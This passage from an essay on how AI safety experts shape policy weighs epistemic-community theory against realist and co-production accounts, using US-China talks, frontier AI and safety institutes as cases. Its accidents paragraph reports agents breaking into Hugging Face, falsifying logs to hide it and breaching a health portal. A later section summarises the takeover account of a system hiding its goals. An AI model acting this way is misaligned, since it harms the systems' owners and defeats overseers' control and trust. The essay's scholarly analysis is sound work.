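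The experts' influence is harder to trace because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A censor and a scientist who fears loss of control can therefore support the same rule for different reasons. China's 2023 regulation of generative AI required safety evaluations, but they mostly served to prevent politically sensitive output, as one would expect from Kalish's account. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes how a system of compulsory registration and testing that began with control of online information now supports rules on companion chatbots and early safeguards for AI agents, which are programs that act with little supervision. Safety experts could therefore benefit from a system that the state built for censorship.

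### Company influence

Companies can limit what experts achieve because governments depend on them for knowledge of the technology. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied this influence through 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Their interviewees included congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks, and the team contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They were looking for regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. The interviewees named these channels most often:

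| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards certain risks, remedies and measures of safety |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research and supply computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their models and publicise favourable examples |
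| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content and host events with news organisations |

These figures count the interviews in which experts called a channel important, but don't measure how far any channel changed policy. Wei also showed interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, and the sample was not random. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had. The strongest figure on access comes from lobbying records cited by Wei and colleagues. The number of lobbyists working on AI-related issues in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them.

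Most interviewees feared that AI companies would obtain weak regulation or none. Companies are often accused of seeking strict rules to keep out smaller competitors, but only three interviewees discussed the use of policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. If most interviewees are right, companies oppose the safety community's main proposals more often than they exploit them, at least in private. Wei and colleagues say many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

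Companies also use the rivalry between states. Their representatives regularly told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. This makes Kalish's explanation difficult to separate from one based on commercial interests, because both predict the same decision. An official who refuses to regulate because of China may have reached that view by studying the balance of power or heard it from a lobbyist.

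The French case partly separates state power from company interests, because France is not competing with the United States and China for supremacy. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising the technology industry, who later joined the French AI company Mistral. He lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from regulatory requirements. A government can evidently face strong pressure to protect a national company without being a superpower.

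### Safety experts on company payrolls

Many specialists in AI safety work for the companies whose products they consider dangerous. Their financial interest in the outcome threatens their reputation for impartiality, and Haas argues that a community's power depends on that reputation. Excluding them would leave governments with few people to consult. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that AI resembled nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible leaders on AI policy had no ties to industry and were unlikely to seek work there after leaving government.

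Company experts also know things that outsiders don't, because they can examine a model before its release, follow its training and see unpublished test results. But their employers can restrict what they say. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing an agreement never to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

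The company scientists who stood by their findings on ozone show that such experts can be independent. But chemists elsewhere could measure the same reactions and sample the same air, so a scientist who misreported the results risked exposure. Nobody outside an AI company can repeat a test on a model the company has not released, which means officials have to rely more on the expert's character and on what the company permits.

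A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Even if all of these experts are honest, officials would still hear a biased selection of expert opinion, because only some honest people receive professorships, advisory posts and invitations.

Company safety policies show how closely the two roles can overlap. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to adopt stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. A follower of Haas would see this as the policy enterprise of safety experts, who have turned their causal beliefs into rules. An interviewee at a think tank cited such announcements as a way for companies to set the agenda for regulation. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the experts may have wanted the safeguards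 and their employer may also have wanted officials to start from rules it had written.

Officials move into the companies as well. According to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra leads national security policy at Anthropic after coordinating the Biden administration's strategies for technology competition with China. His counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, was acting under-secretary for policy at the Pentagon. So some of the people who advise governments on AI for companies recently shaped the governments' own strategy. Both hold policy posts, however, so their moves are not evidence of how independent the companies' safety researchers are.

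Safety experts employed by AI companies can belong to an epistemic community, since Haas's definition does not require members to be free of outside interests. But governments should not count them as independent advisers on questions that affect their employer's profits without further evidence of independence, such as a record of taking positions against the employer's interests. Even that evidence can mislead, because a warning that a product is dangerously powerful may also advertise its power.

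### What power leaves unexplained

Power may explain why Biden's order was revoked, but not what it contained. Its definition of the models that most concerned the government included those that could evade human control through deception. Neither superpower rivalry nor company profits would lead an official to that idea. AI safety researchers had been discussing it for years, and the drafters very likely got it from them.

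The Chinese association is similarly hard to explain as only a way to attend international meetings, since China could have sent delegates with a general statement about cooperation. The document at the Paris launch proposed early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also described evaluation, research and standard setting as the work of safety institutes. Singer and colleagues note that these are largely the three functions Britain had given its own institute, and they infer that technical ideas can spread between rival states when they complement national interests.

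The power account is therefore still useful, but it explains less. If testing a model before release delays it by a month and makes an accident in the developer's own country less likely, that country's government may accept the delay whatever its rival does, because its own citizens benefit. But a country that halts all advanced training alone loses its lead and remains exposed to its rival's mistakes, so it has reason to wait for a promise it can verify. Rivalry would therefore be a much weaker obstacle to testing than to a halt, even if experts recommended both with equal confidence.

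Sheehan bases his proposal for American and Chinese policy on this distinction. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce risks because it considers this essential to its own security, and the two would exchange some methods and information without binding agreements. He expects decisions to follow "the cold calculus of national (and political) self-interest", and a realist could accept almost all of his argument.

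The calculation nevertheless depends on what a government believes. Officials will see testing for loss of control as protection if they take the risk seriously, but only as a burden if they consider it a fantasy, so two governments with the same power could choose different policies. Sheehan also observes that even leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it becomes more powerful, and Haas expects governments to turn to experts under this kind of uncertainty. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared governance documents from both countries to find subjects they might discuss productively. This method makes sense only if the two countries' views of risk can overlap while their strategic interests conflict.

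### The American and Chinese dialogue of 2026

The US and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI under Biden. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), they recognised a need in November 2023 for formal talks about the technology's risks and opportunities. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These results, which fall within the years that Kalish studied, were modest and required little of either government.

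Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue after their summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Later that week Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the alert channel and what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

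*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a speech in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also mentioned keeping human judgement in command of the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that he ruled out autonomy for "major military actions" and said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

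Much of this fits the power account. The bargain left out chips, the most valuable strategic asset. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had called in July for AI to be a "symphony of international cooperation", but cooperation also suits a country that wants more say over the rules and more users for its models. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

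The dialogue is harder to reconcile with the claim that competition sidelined safety experts altogether. In February 2025 Trump's vice president mocked worries about safety in front of foreign governments. By November 2026 the same administration was offering to compare safety tests with its main rival. Competition had not eased between those dates, so it can't explain the change, just as it can't explain why Trump revoked Biden's order.

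Accidents offer a better explanation. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an agent was a likely trigger for the new channel. Haas would see a crisis that drove officials to seek advice, while a realist would say that the danger had grown large enough to affect national interests. Both accounts fit, but they differ mainly over whether officials needed experts to explain what the accidents meant.

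The content of the agreement only partly settles this. Governments could have thought of an emergency channel without AI safety experts, since Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. Testing advanced models before release is more distinctive, because safety researchers had promoted it and the institutes had practised it. But this similarity doesn't prove that the experts caused the change. To show that, a researcher would have to find out who drafted Bessent's proposals and whom the drafters consulted.

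The channel could still give the experts a lasting role. Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then need a common threshold for warning each other. Technical staff would have to run the system, possibly within existing safety institutions. However, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the governments had not yet settled the channel's details.

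The promise about military decisions is weaker than it sounds, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds still counts as involved in the decision. Governments would also find it as hard to verify as any other limit on military software. The agreement also lets both countries keep developing military AI. Kalish's argument would be harder to defend if either government accepted a measure that slowed its own leading companies or opened their laboratories to foreign inspectors. Neither had announced such a concession by the end of the Shenzhen summit.

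## The view that knowledge and political order are made together

Haas and his realist critics disagree about how much experts matter, but both describe experts as first working out what is happening and then taking their conclusions to a government, which follows or ignores them. Scholars in science and technology studies, a field that examines how science and society affect each other, doubt this order. By the time an adviser arrives, officials have usually paid for some of the research, set up the office that requests the advice and decided which kinds of people count as experts.

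This position is called co-production, and its standard statement is in *States of Knowledge* (2004), a collection of essays that Sheila Jasanoff edited and introduced. She defines co-production as the proposition that our ways of knowing and representing the world "are inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it".

Unemployment is a simple example. A government that wants to pay benefits to people without work has to define who they are and hire statisticians to count them. Once it publishes the figure, economists build theories on it and voters use it to judge ministers, which gives ministers a reason to care about the definition. People were out of work before the state counted them, but the unemployment rate depends on how the state chose to define unemployment.

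Jasanoff rejects both the idea that science simply mirrors nature and the idea that it is a by-product of political interests. Co-production is therefore compatible with the dangers of AI being real. It implies that when a government decides which dangers to study and who should study them, it is also partly deciding who will have authority over the technology.

The word has another meaning in sustainability research, where it refers to scientists doing research with the people a problem affects. In the Future Earth interview *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’*, Jasanoff distinguishes this from her own usage, which she says is much more about what things are and how they ought to be than about knowledge.

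She divides research on co-production into two strands. Constitutive work is about how a new object, such as the human genome or a climate model, becomes something that people can name, study and govern. Interactional work is about how people settle conflicts over knowledge between science and politics when both are already in place. Litfin's account of how officials reframed ozone science is mostly interactional. AI raises constitutive questions more often, because several of the things governments now regulate had no agreed name a few years ago.

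### The criticism of Haas

The most direct criticism of Haas in Jasanoff's collection comes from Clark Miller, who studies science in global governance. Citing Haas, Miller writes that studies of environmental politics generally trace the authority of ideas to their accuracy about nature and the authority of expert bodies to their monopoly on objective knowledge. He considers this inadequate. Scientists can interpret the same findings in several ways, and people can use each interpretation in competing policy arguments, so a theory of expert influence has to explain how one version prevailed. Miller refers readers to a 1996 essay by Jasanoff for an explicit critique of Haas.

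Part of this charge is unfair, because in 1992 Haas treated knowledge as accepted belief and left open whether it was true. The rest is harder to answer. Haas starts with a problem that governments already regard as theirs, such as a thinning ozone layer, and asks who explains it to them, while Miller asks how governments came to regard it as theirs.

His example is climate change. For most of the twentieth century, meteorologists treated climate as the average of local weather. More than 1,100 of the 1,200 pages in the US Department of Agriculture's *Climate and Man* (1941) dealt with regional farming, the distribution of crops and data for individual states. In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences considered estimates that carbon dioxide might warm the climate by a few degrees. It observed that natural changes had sometimes been catastrophic locally but had not stopped "the steady advance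 of civilization". That assessment gave no reason to found a world institution.

In 1988, however, governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the science and suggest what a treaty might contain, and they completed a framework treaty in 1992. The forecasts had not become more alarming, since the IPCC expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, well within the range the Academy had discussed. In Miller's account, the idea of climate had changed. Computer models allowed scientists to represent it as one system that connected the atmosphere, oceans and vegetation, and a global system seemed to need global institutions. The IPCC then strengthened its uncertain authority by presenting climate change as a risk to the global environment, and experts as politically neutral agents who could define the problem.

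The comparison is suggestive, but other things changed too. By 1988, scientists had two more decades of measurements, and the Montreal treaty had just shown that governments could agree to limit emissions of a gas. Miller's own evidence also complicates his account. The global models made it possible to see climate differently, but the Academy repeated its local view in 1983, when the models were already available.

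Scholars also disagree about when science should engage with policy. Lidskog and Sundqvist (2015) report in *When Does Science Matter?* that international relations scholars argue science gains political influence by staying away from policy until scientists have reached a consensus. Lidskog and Sundqvist think this literature concentrates on the formal design of advisory bodies, and that science and technology studies could improve it by drawing attention to context and informal factors. The advice to wait for consensus fits AI safety badly. In 2023, Britain founded an institute to test advanced models while researchers still disagreed about whether loss of control was a realistic danger, and part of the institute's job was to produce evidence on that question.

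Researchers using the two approaches sometimes study different questions. *From Expert Communities to Epistemic Arrangements* (2014) sorts research on expertise in international relations into three generations. Scholars in the first treat experts as actors who cause political outcomes, as Haas does. Those in the second examine how expert language helps constitute international politics, and those in the third study what experts do in practice. Most co-productionist work on AI safety has so far been about language.

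### Pictures of the future

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of a future that technology will bring about or threaten, and it guides present policy. Jasanoff's 2015 definition is narrower: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can achieve. For example, a 1960s government that imagined a nation running on cheap nuclear power would fund reactors and train nuclear engineers, and both would later make that future harder to abandon.

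Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev apply the concept to AI risk in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). They compare three groups: people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, "accelerationists" who want to develop it as fast as possible, and critical scholars who focus on the harm it does now. They chose one manifesto-like text to represent each group.

*The Problem* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Oldenburg and Papyshev call the largest and most established organisation concerned with extinction from AI. Accelerationists have few formal organisations, so the second text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), is by an individual, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The third text is the research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a well-known critical research group.

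Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text: what future it describes, who wins or loses in that future, which values it emphasises, how it places AI in the history of science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice. They then looked at what each answer would imply for regulation and where the texts agreed. The table summarises their results.

| Question | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
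|---|---|---|---|
| What future? | Human extinction, unless governments act | Growing abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Who should lead? | Governments, through global coordination | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities that technology affects |
| What is technology? | A process that could escape human control | The solution to every material problem | A political struggle in which people may refuse to build |
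| What happens otherwise? | Catastrophe | Stagnation | Deeper inequality |

Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends, and so leaves little room for other policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same way of thinking in governments. They argue that the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in Biden's executive order equates the scale of training with danger, and that the European Union's AI Act assumes officials can identify risks in advance and that those risks will stay the same wherever people use a system. They prefer what they call pragmatic governance, in which regulators collect evidence of harm, try out rules on a small scale and revise them.

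"Deterministic" is too strong a word for the first of these texts. It predicts disaster only if people fail to act, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI leaves a narrow window for action. The criticism applies better to MIRI's presentation of a global halt as the only remedy, since someone could accept its account of the danger and prefer mandatory testing.

The choice of texts also limits what the study can show. MIRI is at the pessimistic end of the AI safety community, and many safety researchers work at companies that train the systems it wants to stop. Three texts can illustrate three ways of talking about AI, but they can't show how many people in each group talk that way. By Jasanoff's definition, an imaginary also needs institutional backing, which a manifesto on a website doesn't have by itself. The definition refers to desirable futures, so applying it to a vision of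 extinction stretches it, although one could describe survival as the future that MIRI desires.

Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the largest gap in their account: they do not explain how these ideas reach policymakers. They mention lobbying and the media as possible routes and recommend interviews. Without that evidence, a resemblance between a manifesto and a law may have another cause. For example, a regulator with no view about the future of humanity might choose the same computing threshold for convenience, because officials can calculate how much computing a company plans to use before training starts but can measure what a model does only afterwards.

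### One word for several dangers

People who expect very different futures still have to write laws together, and sharing terms helps. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for things that several groups share but use differently. They had studied a zoology museum in Berkeley, where professional biologists, amateur collectors and trappers all handled the same animal specimens. Trappers who wanted to be paid and biologists who wanted evidence about evolution could still agree on how to label a skin.

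In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Victor Wang describes "safety" as a boundary object in AI policy. He compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights uses the conventional engineering sense of safety, which means keeping risks acceptably low in normal use, and counts discrimination among those risks. SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature had passed when he wrote, was mainly about preventing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang traces this second meaning of safety to cybernetics, an early science of control in machines and living things, and draws on Ahmed and colleagues' description of AI safety as an epistemic culture.

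A system can be safe under one meaning and unsafe under the other. A program that rejects qualified women for jobs is unsafe under the Blueprint but not under SB 1047. A chatbot that treats every user equally might still help one of them make a biological weapon.

Biden's executive order used "safe" for both kinds of concern and several others, including biosecurity, civil rights and job losses. Wang thinks this vagueness helps different groups cooperate. It can also hide their disagreements from them. He points to American limits on chip exports. These are mostly about competition with China, but officials can also present them as a safety measure because they restrict who can build advanced systems. If the competition itself makes a catastrophe more likely, calling the limits a safety measure hides the trade-off. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security, so it can be used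 in a similar way.

Kamala Harris, then vice president, openly exploited the vagueness at the British summit in November 2023. She asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when her abusive partner threatened her with a fake sexual image. Harris used the vocabulary of people who worry about extinction to draw attention to someone they had not been discussing, and Wang interprets her as asking "safety for whom?"

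SB 1047 offers a rough test of whether precise terms break coalitions, as they should if loose terms hold them together. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill about two weeks after Wang's article appeared. He complained that it applied to the largest models regardless of their purpose or whether they made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In effect, he used the broader meaning of safety to reject a bill based on the narrower one. But technology companies had lobbied hard against the bill, and Newsom may simply have needed a respectable reason to side with them.

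### Competing expert frames

Unlike a boundary object, which helps groups avoid a disagreement, a frame helps one of them win it. The political scientist Robert Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them prominent, so that people see a particular problem, cause and remedy. Hendrik Schopmans applied this idea to AI specialists in *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat* (2022), a study of expert frames and what he calls the "epistemic politics" of AI governance. In his approach, experts not only answer officials' questions but also compete to define what kind of problem AI is, and the winners help determine whose expertise a government will want.

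The title names two ways of defining the problem with AI. "Coded bias" recalls a 2020 documentary about Joy Buolamwini, a researcher who found that commercial programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. In this frame, the causes are unrepresentative data and careless companies, and the remedy is an independent audit or a ban on certain uses. The relevant experts include sociologists, civil rights lawyers and people harmed by these systems. In the existential frame, the cause is a system whose abilities exceed its developers' control. A government that accepts this frame will want computer scientists who can test for dangerous abilities, and may also want to limit training.

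Both frames could be accurate, since a model may discriminate today and its successor may become dangerous. Officials can therefore choose one frame without rejecting the other as false. Frames differ in this way from Haas's causal beliefs. An expert who is right about a cause can still lose influence because officials are attending to a different problem.

Schopmans published the study a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so the dispute he examined predates the public alarm that followed. Critics of AI safety have since argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. However,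 members of the public may be able to worry about both even when a government office with a fixed budget cannot attend to both.

Officials can also use a frame in speeches without basing law on it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The EU's AI Act, adopted the next year, still classified most systems by their use, as the Commission had proposed in 2021, and set strict duties in areas such as employment and policing. But legislators added rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, so the extinction frame probably influenced the law without replacing its structure.

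### How "frontier AI" acquired its meaning

The category "frontier AI" shows more clearly how a term and an institution can shape each other. Researchers had used the term "frontier models" loosely for some time before it entered policy in 2023. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

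The British government already had a Foundation Model Taskforce. "Foundation model" is Stanford University's term for a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The term describes how a system works without implying that the system is dangerous. In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and after the November summit it became the AI Safety Institute. For the summit, officials defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones available.

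This definition is relative, so a model can leave the frontier when a competitor releases a better one, even though whatever made it dangerous is still there. A government that regulates a category whose membership keeps changing also needs someone to track which models belong to it, which gave the institute a permanent task.

Jasanoff writes that co-production commonly involves making identities, institutions, discourses and representations. The British case has all four. The discourse was the language of the frontier, and the institution was the body that tested frontier models. The institute had to decide what to test for, and its early work covered help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the ability to act independently and the strength of a model's safeguards. These tests made the vague term "frontier" more concrete. An official who asked how dangerous a frontier model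 was could now receive a score, which is a representation in Jasanoff's sense.

They also helped create a professional identity. People who could bring out a large model's hidden abilities became government experts on AI risk. Someone who had spent ten years studying how welfare offices use software knew a lot about harm from AI, but very little about the frontier as the government had defined it.

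A historical parallel in Jasanoff's book helps explain why anyone believed the scores. She discusses Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's work on Robert Boyle, who experimented with an air pump in seventeenth-century England. Few people could see the pump, so Boyle had to persuade absent readers to trust his reports, which meant settling whose testimony counted. Shapin and Schaffer concluded that "solutions to the problem of knowledge are solutions to the problem of social order". The British institute faced a similar difficulty when it published results for five models in May 2024, identifying them only by colours. Readers could not repeat the tests and had to trust the institute because it was part of the state and had access they lacked.

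Scholars of international relations often call a body that connects science with policy a "boundary organization". *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* criticises this metaphor for not matching how the people involved interact. The metaphor suits the institute badly because civil servants there run experiments, and companies help determine what the government can know by choosing which unreleased models to share.

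The companies soon took up the category again, and it then entered the law. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to define the risks they would consider intolerable and, where appropriate, to consider outside evaluations, including those by governments. The term "frontier model" had meant a model about as good as the best, but a law California passed in 2025 defines it as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

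Political decisions also changed what the institute studies. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit it with a pluralistic approach that includes bias along with catastrophic risks. But in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. No new scientific finding that bias was harmless prompted this change. By making it, ministers narrowed the risks their own experts would study and therefore the evidence later ministers would receive.

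Parts of this history fit the other two accounts equally well. Researchers published their definition two months before the government renamed its taskforce, which is the order Haas would expect. One of them, Jade Leung of OpenAI, later became the institute's chief technology officer. A realist would notice that companies promoted the category early, and that rules limited to the most advanced models do not apply to most commercial software. Co-production explains more of what happened after the institute was created, when its tests began to determine what the researchers' term meant in practice.

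### The problem of prediction

The usual objection to co-production is that nothing could contradict it. If knowledge shapes politics and politics shapes knowledge, any sequence of events will confirm the idea. It gives no reason to expect one outcome over another and cannot be used to work out what would have happened if the experts had believed something else. Miller treats the lack of an independent first cause as typical of co-productionist accounts. Such accounts accurately describe how institutions develop, but the lack of a first cause is awkward in a theory of influence and makes it difficult to treat beliefs, networks and access as separate channels.

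Jasanoff concedes much of this in advance. She calls co-production an "idiom", a way of interpreting events, rather than a full theory with predictive power. She writes that it calls for illustration more than proof, and that prediction is "the hardest case". She is also aware that an account in which everything is connected may explain nothing, and quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's remark that "everything is not effectively connected to everything".

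The best reply is to compare countries. If the same science takes different forms in countries with different political traditions, the science alone can't explain the difference. John Carson makes such a comparison for the science of intelligence in his chapter of Jasanoff's book. In the early twentieth century, American schools adopted standardised, privately run intelligence tests, while France relied on a state school system that measured merit by performance against common standards. Carson attributes the contrast to different ideas of equality. Americans publicly disavowed hierarchies of merit and wanted a scientific-looking way to sort people, whereas the French wanted to show that their existing hierarchy was open to everyone.

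Powerful AI models allow a similar comparison, because governments sorted much the same technology into different categories, which engineers could not have derived from the models themselves. Britain used the term "frontier AI" and at first relied on voluntary testing. Biden's order used "dual-use foundation models", taking "dual-use" from the control of military technology, and required companies to report to the government. The European Union chose "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which resembles the vocabulary of banking regulation. The EU presumes that a model belongs to this class if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, one-tenth of the American threshold, and imposes legal duties on its developer.

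Britain would probably have had a testing body even if nobody had promoted the term "frontier AI", since it had already announced £100 million for the taskforce under its old name. But a body whose title referred only to foundation models might have spent more of its money on their everyday uses, such as hiring or medical advice. This is a guess, and we can't tell how much of the policy's content came from the name and how much from the people the government hired.

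A stricter test would compare when researchers and governments took up each risk. If Haas is right, risks should appear in researchers' work before governments test for them. Under co-production, researchers should also take up some risks because an institute has begun to measure them or fund their study. Researchers came first on weapons and cyberattacks, since Anderljung and colleagues had listed both before the institute existed. Risks that entered the debate after 2023 would provide a better test, because by then many of the people studying them depended on governments or companies for access to the models.

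## Whether AI safety fits the definition

All three accounts of expert influence assume there is an identifiable group of AI safety experts. Haas's theory requires that the group's members share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim, and that outsiders regard them as experts. AI safety meets some of these requirements much better than others, and how well it meets them depends on who counts as a member.

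### A study of the field's culture

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, makes the fullest argument for using the label. It argues that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Longtermism is the view that people in the far future should count heavily in today's decisions, and an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

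Ahmed described the start of the project in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. To find out who did AI safety work, she and her colleagues began with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried before his companies collapsed. They also looked early on at 80,000 Hours, a careers website that ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Their analysis covers four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

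They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. In the paper's opening example, a computer science student reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that surpass human intelligence, and decides to work on the risk. The student takes a job at an AI company and spends free time reading safety research on the forums. The network that recruited the student also supplies this research and, through it, a sense of which arguments are good.

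Starting from the Future Fund probably made the community look more united than it was. The fund favoured people whose ideas its staff shared, so a study that begins with its grants will find many effective altruists and may miss, for example, a security engineer who came to similar worries another way. Ahmed told Overthink that not everyone she had interviewed identified as an effective altruist or believed in longtermism. Some of those interviews may have been for a second project, since Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where she worked, announced separate research on the working practices of people in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

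An epistemic culture also differs from an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the concept in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), which compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. When an experiment went wrong, the physicists studied their own detector at length to understand the error, while the biologists usually varied the procedure and tried again. Each group had its own routines for producing and certifying knowledge, but its members did not have to agree on any question of policy.

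Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community as a community with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Their definition covers principled beliefs and notions of validity but leaves out causal beliefs and the policy enterprise. A field could therefore meet it even if its members disagreed about why AI is dangerous and what governments should do about it.

### Principled beliefs

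Members of the AI safety community come closest to Haas's definition in their values. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of the research organisation FAR.AI. All of them accepted to some degree that AI poses an existential risk. They agreed partly because of whom he chose to approach, but the shared concern explains why people with very different ideas about the technology regard themselves as colleagues.

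Members of an epistemic community do not need a common moral philosophy, because Haas asks only for a shared value that gives them a reason to act. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, 63.9 per cent of the users of LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety writing appears, embrace consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, but more than a third do not. Someone who believes in a duty to future generations and someone who adds up expected welfare can both want to prevent extinction.

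Members of the AI safety community share the value of preventing extinction, but almost everyone else holds it too. They differ in giving this aim priority over harms that are already happening, and their critics attack them for this. The shared value therefore distinguishes the community only when combined with a belief that the catastrophe is likely enough to deserve that priority.

### Causal beliefs

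Members agree less about what would cause a catastrophe. Seven of McLean's interviewees accepted, to varying degrees, the standard account of an AI takeover. In this account, someone builds a capable system whose goals differ from those of its operators. It may behave well at first so that nobody modifies it, and it later seizes control because control would help it achieve almost any goal. Two explicitly rejected this account. The views of the other eight are unclear because the interviews did not all cover the same topics.

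Alex Turner, one of the two, pointed out that language models usually understand what a person wants from a few words, whereas in the older arguments AI systems behaved like genies that misread every wish. He thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human ordered it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and the chance of extreme and permanent inequality, which worried her more, at about 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield feared that systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that banks and other institutions depend on.

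These beliefs lead to different policies. If the danger comes from goals that a system hides, a government should test for deception before release. If it comes from the people giving the system orders, controlling who can use it matters more. Belrose wanted to speed up open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, so that a small elite could not monopolise the technology. Another interviewee considered the misuse of open-source models the main existential threat.

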